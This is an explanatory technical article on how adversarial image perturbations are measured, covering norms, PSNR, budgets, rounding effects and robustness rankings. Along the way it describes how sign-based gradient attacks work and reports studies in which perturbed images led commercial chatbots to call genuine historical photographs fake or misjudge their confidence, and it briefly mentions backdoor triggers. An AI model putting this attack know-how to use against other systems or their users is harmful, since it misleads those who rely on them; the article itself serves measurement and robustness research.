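# Measuring adversarial image perturbations with L2 and L-infinity norms, PSNR, SSIM and embedding cosine similarity

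## Two questions about a perturbed image, and four examples

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen so that a machine-learning model gets the image wrong while people still see the same picture. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. In the version in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network labels the original "Panda" but mislabels the altered copy, although the two look identical to the human eye. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) brought the effect to light in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they altered photographs by a typical amount of about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave the label "ostrich" to every altered picture they displayed.

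The problem has persisted since AlexNet. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards institute NIST, lists cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked commercial chatbots whether the pictures were genuine. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in all of them. On newer models, the method in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded 66.7% of the time, averaged over three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus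 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Anyone who presents an adversarial image claims both that people do not see the perturbation and that it changes the model's response. Zhang and colleagues require an attack to meet two conditions at once: the model's response must serve the attacker's aim, and an observer must notice nothing wrong. A perturbation can easily meet one condition and fail the other. The conditions also need different kinds of evidence, because the first concerns the inside of a network and the second concerns human eyesight.

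### The image as a list of numbers

To a computer, a colour image is a list of brightness values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size for vision models, has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1, so a change of one level (a step of 1 on the original scale) becomes 1/255, or about 0.004, and a change of eight levels becomes about 0.031. Some researchers use other scales. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) rescales its medical images to run from −1 to 1, where the same change is numerically twice as large.

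The clean image, x, is the original. The perturbation, δ, is a second list of n numbers, each giving the change in one value of x. The perturbed image is x + δ. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, uses the same notation. Every value in the sum must stay between 0 and 1, because a screen cannot show anything darker than black or brighter than white.

Attackers in these experiments work under a budget, the largest perturbation they allow themselves. They usually state it as a bound on a norm, a single number for the size of the whole list δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes over all values. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits any pattern of changes in which no value moves by more than eight levels. The choice of norm tends to depend on the attack. *A Classifier-Agnostic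 Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) pairs some well-known methods with L-infinity and others with L2.

The claim that nobody can see the change often rests only on a small budget, which is fairly weak evidence. Curl and colleagues test budgets from 2/255, which they call near-imperceptible, to 32/255, which they call clearly visible. Zhang and colleagues use 8/255 by default but go up to 32/255 for some pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes. By Curl's description, a person would notice something wrong with those pictures, though perhaps not what it was.

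### Whether people see the change

Imperceptibility, in the strict sense, means that people cannot tell the perturbed image from the clean one under stated viewing conditions. The basic unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change at which an observer reports seeing a difference. Because this varies between people, Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, put the threshold at the distortion that a randomly chosen observer detects half the time. In a test where observers must pick the worse of two images, this threshold corresponds to 75% correct answers, because half the observers see the difference and half of the others guess right.

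No universal threshold exists. The threshold varies with display size, viewing distance and room lighting, and Mohammadi and colleagues ask researchers to report these conditions with any value. It also depends on the picture, since busy texture hides distortions that stand out against a smooth sky, and on the method of comparison. When a display alternates rapidly between the clean and altered images, the difference flickers, and people notice changes they would miss in still pictures. In the situations that worry security researchers, though, the viewer usually has no clean copy for comparison. The attacker then only needs the image to look ordinary to someone scrolling past it online, which is much easier than making the change imperceptible.

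For larger distortions, researchers often ask people to rate images on a fixed scale. An image's average rating is its mean opinion score. The International Telecommunication Union publishes standard procedures for collecting these ratings, but according to Mohammadi and colleagues, the procedures are often too coarse to distinguish between images of very high quality. Most adversarial perturbations are meant to keep images within that quality range.

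Human tests are slow and expensive, so most papers compute a number instead. The L2 and L-infinity norms are full-reference metrics, which means they need both the clean and the altered image. So are PSNR and SSIM, which engineers use to judge image quality. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale in decibels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. All four metrics depend only on the two images, so Curl and colleagues compute PSNR, SSIM and the L2 norm once per attack and reuse the values for every model on which they try the resulting images.

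Researchers usually test how well each of these measures matches human judgment by computing two correlation coefficients between the measure and human ratings. Pearson's coefficient, the linear correlation, describes how close the relation is to a straight line. Spearman's, the rank correlation, compares only the order of the values. Both run from −1 to 1. If ratings drop every time a measure rises, but by uneven amounts, Spearman's coefficient is exactly −1 and Pearson's is closer to zero.

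### Whether the model reads the image differently

The model's output is the most direct evidence of whether an attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of perturbed images on which the output changes as the attacker wanted. Any wrong answer counts as success in an untargeted attack, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong answer, which is harder to get. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed photographs of public figures, Grok 4.2 failed to name the right person in 95.6% of cases but named the attacker's choice in only 54.4%.

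A success rate records only a yes or no for each image. For a graded measure, researchers look at an earlier stage of the processing, where a network called an encoder turns the image into a list of numbers. This list, the embedding, represents the image's content. The best-known example of an encoder model is CLIP, which *ATAC* (2025) describes as a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Its developers trained the pair on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption receive matching embeddings. CLIP labels an image by choosing the label whose embedding best matches the image's embedding. Developers also build such encoders into vision-language models, the chatbots that accept images, where a shifted embedding can change the chatbot's entire response.

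"Fits best" here means having the highest cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Unless stated otherwise, embedding cosine similarity compares the clean image with the perturbed one. In a targeted attack, the attacker also cares about the similarity between the perturbed image and the target, and wants it to be high.

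A low cosine similarity between the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images is a sign of semantic disruption, meaning that the perturbation changes what a model takes the image to show but not what it means to people. The strength of this evidence depends on which encoder produced the embeddings. Attackers who cannot inspect a commercial model tune their perturbations on public encoders and hope that the effect carries over. A low similarity on an encoder used for tuning shows mainly that the tuning worked. A held-out encoder, used only to measure the perturbation's effect, gives a better idea of how the perturbation will affect other models.

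### Which direction is better

PSNR and SSIM go up as the two images become more alike, while the L2 and L-infinity norms go down. Whether greater similarity is desirable depends on who is comparing the images.

| Measure | Attacker | Robustness tester | Person protecting pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | lower | higher at the point of failure | lower |
| L-infinity norm | lower | higher at the point of failure | lower |
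| PSNR | higher | lower at the point of failure | higher |
| SSIM | higher | lower at the point of failure | higher |
| Embedding cosine similarity (clean against perturbed) | lower | higher at a given budget | lower |

The attacker wants a change that nobody sees and that moves the embedding a long way. The robustness tester runs the same attacks but hopes they fail, and so wants the opposite values. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of attack for such tests. A fixed-budget attack maximizes the damage within a given bound, and a good model keeps its embedding close to the clean one. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and for a good model that perturbation is large, with correspondingly poor PSNR and SSIM. Developers can also train models to resist these attacks. *Robust CLIP* (2024) retrains CLIP's image encoder so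 that perturbations move its embeddings less, while embeddings of clean images stay near their old values. *LORE* (2025) aims for a better balance between those two goals.

Some people take the attacker's role to protect their own pictures. They perturb their portraits or paintings before posting them, so that nobody can use the files to teach an image generator their face or style. In *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization*, Ye, Chen and Wang (2025) compared eight such methods. They treat higher PSNR and SSIM between the clean and protected pictures as better, because the owner wants the picture to look untouched. They judge the protection itself by how poor the generator's output is, and there they also use PSNR, but with *lower* values as better. A reader therefore has to check which two images each PSNR value compares.

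### Four perturbations of one image

The measures can be compared on equal terms by applying four simple perturbations, A to D, to the same colour image. The image is 224 by 224 pixels, with every value between 8 and 247 on the 0 to 255 scale, and it contains a dark patch in which no value exceeds 76. These limits leave room for every change described here, so no value has to be clipped at 0 or 255.

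Perturbation A changes each of the 150,528 values by 8 levels, up or down with equal probability and independently of the others. This adds a fine coloured grain to the whole picture.

Perturbation B also changes every value by 8 levels, but with signs chosen to move an encoder's embedding. The idea comes from the fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced against classifiers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains intuitively that the method determines for each pixel whether raising or lowering it helps the attack, then shifts all the pixels at once. In B, a change helps if it turns the embedding away from that of the clean image.

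The changes in A and B have the same sizes, so any difference in their effect has to come from the signs. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why signs matter using a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose that all n weights have magnitude m and that every input changes by ε. If the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, every product increases by εm and the total increases by εmn. With random signs, the changes in the products mostly cancel. Their expected sum is zero, and its typical size is only εm√n. For n = 150,528, the matched signs therefore have about 388 times the effect of random ones. Real encoders are not linear, so the exact factor may differ, but the same mechanism applies.

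Experiments on small images of handwritten digits support this. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations with an average size of 0.058 on the 0-to-1 scale, made for one particular network, caused it to misclassify every image. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused that network no errors. Goodfellow and colleagues compared random and adversarial changes as training data for defending a network. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial images. Training on images with random plus-or-minus changes, much like A, gave little protection against adversarial changes like B, lowering the error rate only to 86.2%. Training on adversarial images lowered it to 17.9%.

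Perturbation C adds 8 levels to every value. Each value changes by as much as in A and B, but all the changes are in the same direction, so edges and textures keep their shape and the image looks slightly brighter.

Perturbation D changes only the dark patch of 10 by 10 pixels, about 0.2% of the picture. It raises each of the patch's 300 values by 179 levels, which turns the dark square pale and gives D almost the same L2 norm as the other three perturbations. D has the shape of an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker sticks onto a real object. Guo and colleagues describe stickers on traffic signs that caused misclassification in more than 80% of field trials, though those stickers had optimised patterns and D is a plain square.

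Strictly speaking, only B is adversarial, because only B has a pattern that someone chose for its effect on a model. A, C and D are controls.

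## The L2 and L-infinity norms

If δ₁ to δₙ are the changes to an image's n colour values, the two norms that attackers use for their budgets are

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|)

The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance in n dimensions, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. Both are Lp norms, which raise each absolute change to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. L-infinity is the limit as p grows, because the largest change increasingly dominates the sum. This section later uses the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and L0, which counts the values that changed.

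All sizes here are on the 0-to-1 scale unless they are given in brightness levels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* uses the same convention. Changing one greyscale pixel from black to white then has size 1 in either norm, instead of 255. Sizes on other scales can be misleading. In a well-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, one brightness level corresponds to a step of 0.007 instead of 0.004 because of how their network converts images to real numbers.

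### How the two norms limit each other

Let M be the L-infinity norm of δ. One of the terms under the square root in the L2 norm is M², and the other terms cannot be negative, so the L2 norm is at least M. None of the n terms exceeds M², so their sum is at most nM², and the L2 norm is at most √n times M. Together:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n ‖δ‖∞

The left inequality is an equality when only one value changes, and the right one is an equality when every value changes by the same amount. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these inequalities to extend its proofs from L2 to L-infinity attacks. For a 224 by 224 colour image, √n is about 388, so one norm determines the other only to within a factor of about 388.

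The four example perturbations show how much room that leaves:

| Perturbation | Values changed | Change to each | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (random signs) | 150,528 | 8 levels up or down | 0.031 | 12.17 |
| B (signs chosen against an encoder) | 150,528 | 8 levels up or down | 0.031 | 12.17 |
| C (uniform brightening) | 150,528 | 8 levels up | 0.031 | 12.17 |
| D (pale square) | 300 | 179 levels up | 0.702 | 12.16 |

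The L2 norm is √150,528 × 8/255 for A, B and C and √300 × 179/255 for D, so the four are practically equal by this measure. D's L-infinity norm is 22 times as large as that of the others.

Reporting both norms lets the reader calculate a lower bound on the number of values that changed, by dividing L2 by L-infinity and squaring the result. For D this is (12.16/0.702)², or 300, which is exact because all of D's changes are equal.

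### Spread-out and concentrated change

An L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out D. Within D's 10 by 10 square, it limits the L2 norm to √300 × 8/255, or about 0.54. But it allows every value in the image to change by 8/255 at once, so the maximum total energy (the sum of squared changes) grows in proportion to the size of the image.

An L2 budget instead caps the total energy of the perturbation and lets the attacker put it anywhere in the image. With a budget of 12.17, an attacker could add faint grain to the whole picture, as in A, or turn a square of 7 by 7 pixels from pure black to pure white, a change with an L2 norm of √147, or about 12.12.

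The choice of norm also affects the attack. For a small enough perturbation δ, a network is close to linear, so its output score rises by about g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where the gradient g holds the score's sensitivity to each input value. Suppose the attacker wants to raise that score as much as possible.

Under an L-infinity budget ε, each term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|. The attacker maximizes every term at once by moving each value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, for a total gain of ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient because the budget limits each value separately.

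Under an L2 budget r, a larger change to one value leaves less of the budget for the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the gain at r‖g‖₂, and the attacker reaches this cap only when δ is proportional to g. The most sensitive values therefore change the most.

Take a model with four inputs and g = (3, 1, 1, 1):

| Step | Gain | L2 norm | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of g: (1, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 2 | 1 |
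| Proportional to g: (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 6.93 | 2 | 1.73 |
| Proportional to g, shrunk to fit L-infinity: (1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 4 | 1.15 | 1 |

When both steps have an L2 norm of 2, the proportional step gains 6.93 and the sign step gains 6, but their largest entries are 1.73 and 1 respectively. If no entry may exceed 1, the sign step gains 6 and the proportional step gains only 4. It therefore makes little sense to call one attack stronger without saying which norm is limited. The two steps coincide only when all the gradient's non-zero entries have the same magnitude and the sign step leaves the zero entries unchanged.

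For a linear classifier, the sign step is the worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear model with a single output, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% when they moved every value by 0.25 in the worst direction. Deep networks are linear only locally, so stronger attacks take many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing the result back inside the budget. L-infinity attacks do this by limiting each value's change to ε, and L2 attacks by scaling down the whole perturbation.

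Real attacks show the same pattern as the four-input example. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured nine attacks that add small noise to images. Perturbations from the L2 attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had about a quarter of the L2 norm of those from the fast gradient sign method, but a slightly larger L-infinity norm. Perturbations from DeepFool, which also minimizes the L2 norm, had less than half the L2 norm of those from the fast gradient sign method, but more than twice the L-infinity norm.

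An attacker can also mix the norms. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that computes the best step under L1, L2 and L-infinity and picks one of the three for each pixel. On three robust ImageNet classifiers, it left accuracy 2 to 8 percentage points lower than the best single-norm attack did. The comparison is not quite even, because each group of pixels gets its own budget under its own norm, so the combined perturbation need not stay within any of the budgets set for the single-norm attacks.

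### An L2 figure needs a resolution

Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 12.17 on a 224 by 224 colour image. On a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, the same change gives √3,072 × 8/255, or 1.74. On the 299 by 299 images that some networks take, it gives 16.25. The L-infinity norm is 8/255 in all three cases. An L2 norm should therefore be reported with the image size, because a norm of 1.74 could be a change of eight levels in every value of a 32 by 32 image or of about one level in every value of a 224 by 224 image.

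Published comparisons sometimes mismatch L2 and L-infinity budgets. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tests a defence under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 64/255, and calls the two nominally comparable. It finds the L2 attack weaker and attributes this to the L2 constraint spreading the change over all pixels. A simpler explanation is that the L2 budget is much smaller. On a 224 by 224 RGB image, an L2 budget of 64/255 spread evenly changes each channel value by about a sixth of an intensity level, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm up to 48 times as large.

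Tran and colleagues have the same problem. They use an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR, a collection of 32 by 32 images, and halve it for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers usually crop to 224 by 224, even though the larger images have 49 times as many values. Their L2 attacks have little effect on ImageNet. The strongest one lowered the accuracy of a classifier from Engstrom and colleagues from 70.0% to 65.0%. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) attacked what seems to be the same classifier with an L2 budget of 3.0 and lowered its accuracy to 3.4%. Much of the weakness of L2 attacks in Tran and colleagues' results comes from the small budget, though they regard that weakness as the reason L-infinity became the default.

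Dividing the L2 norm by √n corrects for image size. The result is the root-mean-square change, which is 8/255 for A, B and C at any resolution (PSNR is the same quantity in decibels). Dividing by n instead overcorrects, so norms scaled this way shrink as images get larger, even when every value changes by the same amount. Liu and colleagues normalize all their norms by image size, and for attacks with a budget of 8 levels they list an L-infinity norm of 0.003, which is about 8 divided by 3,072.

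### Measure the file, not the array

An attack usually works with real numbers, so saving the result as whole levels changes the perturbation. Rounding to the nearest level removes a change of less than half a level and turns a change of 0.6 into a full level.

Rounding to whole levels when an image is saved can raise or lower the L2 norm of the perturbation. If an attack changes every value of a 224 by 224 image by 0.4 levels, the norm is 0.61 before saving and exactly 0 afterwards. If the change is 0.6 levels, the norm rises from 0.91 to 1.52, which may exceed an L2 budget that the perturbation met before saving. An L-infinity budget of a whole number of levels is safer, since rounding cannot push a change of at most 8 levels past 8.

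Some programs truncate pixel values, dropping everything after the decimal point. An upward change of 0.9 levels then disappears, while a downward change of 0.1 becomes a full level down. *DMS* (2024) treats this loss of information as a cause of failed attacks and proposes using the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down.

Rounding doesn't matter much for large perturbations. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, it rarely affects the success of the fast gradient sign method with changes of 10% of the brightness range. It matters for attacks that search for the smallest possible change, because they stop just past the border between two classes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) finds that rounding sometimes returns such an image to its true class, and that the effect of rounding on the measured distortion is then no longer negligible.

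*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* rounds each adversarial image to whole pixel levels and reports success only if the rounded image still fools the network. When rounding spoils an attack, a search that changes one value at a time by whole levels repairs it, and this repair never failed in the paper's experiments. Being limited to whole levels does not hinder an attacker much. In one extreme example, changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value made a large ImageNet network misclassify a picture.

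Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) describe a good procedure to follow in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*. Their attack distorts how confident a chatbot appears to be in its answer about an image without changing the answer. They keep every step within 8/255 in L-infinity, save the result as an 8-bit image, and run the model again on the saved image to confirm that the answer is unchanged. Anyone who reports a norm should also compute it from the saved image.

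### The budgets in use

Most current budgets come from a few conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. Its budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues kept these values in July 2026 and used an L2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet.

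| Benchmark | L-infinity budget | Largest L2 norm it allows | L2 budget | L2 budget spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 by 32) | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2.3 levels per value |
| ImageNet (at 224 by 224) | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 2.0 levels per value |

Researchers now use 8/255 well beyond small images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* uses it for every attack that needs a budget, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues use it on chatbots with up to 12 billion parameters.

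The L2 and L-infinity budgets used for the same dataset can allow very different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets a single value change by up to 127 levels, while an L-infinity budget of 8/255 limits each value to 8 levels but allows more than three times the total L2 norm. Some researchers choose pairs that match better. *S2O* (2026) tests CIFAR-10 classifiers with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 alongside an L2 budget of 0.5, and with 8/255 alongside 1.5. Both L2 budgets are close to the largest L2 norm that the paired L-infinity budget allows, which is 0.43 for 2/255 and 1.74 for 8/255.

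Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work, where researchers had chosen them so that the perturbed image should keep its true label. This requirement is much weaker than invisibility, since a visibly grainy photograph of a dog still shows a dog. A paper therefore cannot establish that people won't see its perturbation just by citing "the standard budget".

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls the standard limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 unrealistically strong, because even simple detection algorithms identify the attacked images almost perfectly. Other attacks with similar success rates are much harder to detect. The paper adds that results on such small images do not generalize well, since gradient-based attacks seem to become easier to detect at higher resolutions. This evidence concerns detection by software, not by eye,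 but it casts doubt on whether 8/255 describes a realistic attacker.

Even a ranking of defences can mislead if it uses a single budget. Scionis and colleagues varied the budget and re-ranked the classifiers at each one. Under L2, 17 of their 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under L-infinity. They recommend plotting robust accuracy against perturbation size, which seems clearly right where there is enough computing power.

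### Whether robustness carries over

Developers train a robust classifier against attacks that have a budget in some norm. A guarantee in one norm extends to the other, but covering the other norm's usual budget takes a much larger radius than usual. By the inequalities above, protection against every L2 perturbation up to r covers an L-infinity budget ε only if r is at least ε√n. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which deals with network traffic rather than images, calls this mismatch the most important limit on its own guarantee, because an L2 radius of 0.05 does not cover an L-infinity budget of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, covering the L-infinity budget of 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 1.74, more than three times the standard L2 budget of 0.5. To cover that L2 budget, an L-infinity guarantee would have to hold for changes of 127 levels to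 every value.

Without a guarantee, the question is how classifiers fare in practice. Scionis and colleagues attacked 30 of them under each norm. Four cases, with robust accuracy at the standard budgets, show how mixed the picture is:

| Classifier | Trained against | Under L-infinity attack | Under L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Rade (first model) | L-infinity | 57.4% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Rade (second model) | L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% |
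| ImageNet, Chen | L-infinity | 45.3% | 4.8% |
| ImageNet, Debenedetti | L-infinity | 46.1% | 25.6% |

The two CIFAR-10 models share an architecture. Each does better under the norm it was trained on but keeps a good deal of robustness under the other. The two ImageNet models are almost equally accurate under L-infinity, but one is five times as accurate as the other under L2.

Scionis and colleagues also rank the models by a score that covers all perturbation sizes instead of a single budget. The Spearman coefficient between their L2 and L-infinity rankings is about 0.05 for the 20 CIFAR-10 models, which is practically no relation, and about 0.90 for the ten ImageNet models. Training probably explains part of this difference, because all ten ImageNet models were trained against L-infinity attacks, whereas the CIFAR-10 models differ in the norms they were trained on. Training norm cannot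 explain all of it, because the coefficient is still only about 0.46 among the twelve CIFAR-10 models trained on L-infinity alone.

Some other evidence suggests that the two norms agree. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) ranks networks that predict brain activity by how sensitive they are to attack, and the order is broadly the same under L2 and L-infinity, with small differences in exact rank. But the comparison includes both ordinary networks and networks trained to be robust, and the gap between those groups is so large that almost any norm would reveal it. Switching norms seems to change which robust model ranks best, but not which models are identified as fragile.

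A stricter measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every attack tested. It cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy under the most effective attack. The classifier in *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reaches 18.2% union accuracy over L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier methods. Its accuracy under L1 attacks alone is 28.4%, so it labels about one image in ten correctly under the L1 attack but incorrectly under at least one of the others. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it labels 73.6% of clean images correctly and reaches 39.7% union accuracy.

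Training a classifier against more kinds of attack can even make it less robust to some attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) further trains a CIFAR-10 classifier that already resists L-infinity attacks, using one attack at a time, and measures how its resistance to other attacks changes. Training on norm-bounded attacks improved resistance to most "semantic" attacks, which alter an image in ways other than adding bounded noise, but training on most semantic attacks reduced resistance to norm-bounded ones. The total effect over all pairs of attacks was negative.

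### Why researchers keep using norms

The best argument for norms is that anyone can check them. Two people given the clean and perturbed files will compute the same L-infinity norm, without needing a panel of observers or having to choose a reference network. A claim of robustness within a budget is also easy to refute, since it takes only one perturbation within the budget that changes the label. RobustBench, by Croce and colleagues, counts more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and finds it often unclear which defences worked and which had only been tested against weak attacks. A shared budget and a fixed set of attacks at least made the results comparable. RobustBench also lists uses of norm-robust models that have little to do with security, such as transfer learning and making networks easier to interpret.

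Goodfellow and colleagues argue for L-infinity in particular on the basis of pixel precision. An 8-bit file discards all detail finer than one level (1/255), so a sensible classifier should give two images the same label if every value differs by less than that. This is an L-infinity condition because it applies to each value separately. The argument is sound, but it only supports budgets below 1/255, and the usual budgets are four to eight times as large.

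One objection to norms is that they contain no model of human sight. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* acknowledges that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly and leaves open which norm is best. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and cite work on alternatives that bound colour shifts or geometric distortions instead. Only experiments can show whether changes with small norms look small to people, but the formulas already reveal some of the problem. Flipping signs in δ or rearranging its entries changes neither norm, so A, B and C tie exactly in both, although A adds grain and C only brightens the image slightly. Conversely, shifting a sharply textured photograph sideways by one pixel can change many values by dozens of levels, though hardly anyone would notice.

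## PSNR

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is the L2 norm corrected for image size and converted to decibels. Engineers use it mainly to judge compressed images and video.

### From squared error to decibels

The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average squared change:

MSE = (δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²) / n = ‖δ‖₂² / n

PSNR compares this error with the square of L, the largest value a pixel can take. In the form that *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives:

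PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE)

With values between 0 and 1, L is 1. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(n) − 20 log₁₀(‖δ‖₂)

For a 224 by 224 colour image, the first term is 51.78 dB. Perturbations A, B and C have an L2 norm of 12.17, which makes the second term 21.71 dB and the PSNR 30.07 dB. D's norm is slightly smaller, so its PSNR is 30.08 dB. Identical images have an MSE of zero and an infinite PSNR.

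At a fixed image size, only the second term varies, so PSNR ranks perturbations in exactly the reverse order of the L2 norm. Reporting both for images of the same size therefore adds no information. Tran and colleagues report no norms, explaining that their attack mixes several in one image, but they do report PSNR, which is the L2 norm in another form.

PSNR is still more convenient when image sizes differ, because dividing by n corrects for size. The decibel scale is also easy to work with, because doubling a perturbation always lowers PSNR by 6.02 dB.

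Like the L2 norm, PSNR does not depend on where the changes are or on their signs. It also does not depend on the original image, because the MSE stays the same when the same perturbation is added to a different image, as the survey *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Image* (2014) points out. A's grain gets 30.07 dB on both a clear sky and gravel, although gravel hides it far better.

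Different real attacks can also have nearly the same PSNR, like the four examples. In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues measured 23 attack settings on six image collections, with 1,000 altered images per attack and collection. Some were backdoor attacks, which add a pattern that a tampered model has been trained to respond to. One pastes a small square over 5.7% of the pixels, and another blends a faint Hello Kitty picture over nearly the whole image. The mean squared errors of these two attacks, on the 0 to 255 scale, are 948.4 and 944.3.

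### What an L-infinity budget guarantees

If no pixel value changes by more than k levels on the 0 to 255 scale, the MSE is at most k². The PSNR is then at least 20 log₁₀(255/k), regardless of image size.

| L-infinity budget | Largest possible MSE | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 48.1 dB |
| 2/255 | 4 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 16 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 256 | 24.0 dB |
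| 32/255 | 1,024 | 18.0 dB |

A, B and C are exactly at the PSNR floor for 8/255 because they change every value by the full 8 levels. In *Hide and Seek*, images made with the fast gradient sign method under the same budget average 30.42 dB, which is close to the floor. Projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps under that budget, averages 32.75 dB. It changes each value by 5.3 levels on average, compared with 7.6 for the fast gradient sign method. For a known budget, PSNR therefore mostly measures how much of the budget the attack used.

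A high PSNR rules out a large total change to an image, but not a conspicuous change to a single pixel. Turning one black pixel white in a 224 by 224 image gives a PSNR of 47.0 dB, only about 1 dB below the PSNR when every value changes by one level.

### Settings that change the number

Two people can compute different PSNRs from the same pair of files, for example by using different values for the peak, L. For images that run from −1 to 1, such as the medical images that Curl and colleagues used, the largest possible value is 1 but the full range is 2. Setting L to 1 lowers the PSNR by 6.02 dB for the same visible change, so L should be the full range. *New version of Gram-Schmidt Process with inverse for Signal and Image Processing* (2016) defines the peak as the maximum value of the signal. Taken literally, this definition gives dark images a lower PSNR, and an image whose brightest value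 is 128 would lose about 6 dB.

PSNR also depends on how colour is handled. Some researchers in image restoration compute it only on brightness, a weighted average of red, green and blue (the usual weights are 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114). A and C have exactly the same PSNR in RGB, 30.07 dB. On brightness, A rises to about 33.6 dB because its random changes partly cancel in the average, while C stays at 30.07 dB because it raises all three colours together.

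A procedure that NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, wrote for video first fits a straight line from the altered pixel values to the original ones, which removes any overall shift in brightness or contrast. It then computes PSNR from the remaining error. Under this procedure C would have no error and an infinite PSNR, but the fit would not remove A's grain. This is sensible for an engineer who wants to ignore a badly calibrated display, but it would be misleading in an attack paper that did not mention it.

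Computing PSNR with 8-bit numbers can give the wrong result because they overflow. *AudioLift* (2026), which generates video of talking heads, converts pixel values to floating point before subtracting them for this reason. A program that kept 8-bit numbers throughout would store each squared change as its remainder after division by 256. D's squared change of 32,041 would become 41, and D would get 59.0 dB instead of 30.08 dB.

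### Where "30 to 50 dB" comes from

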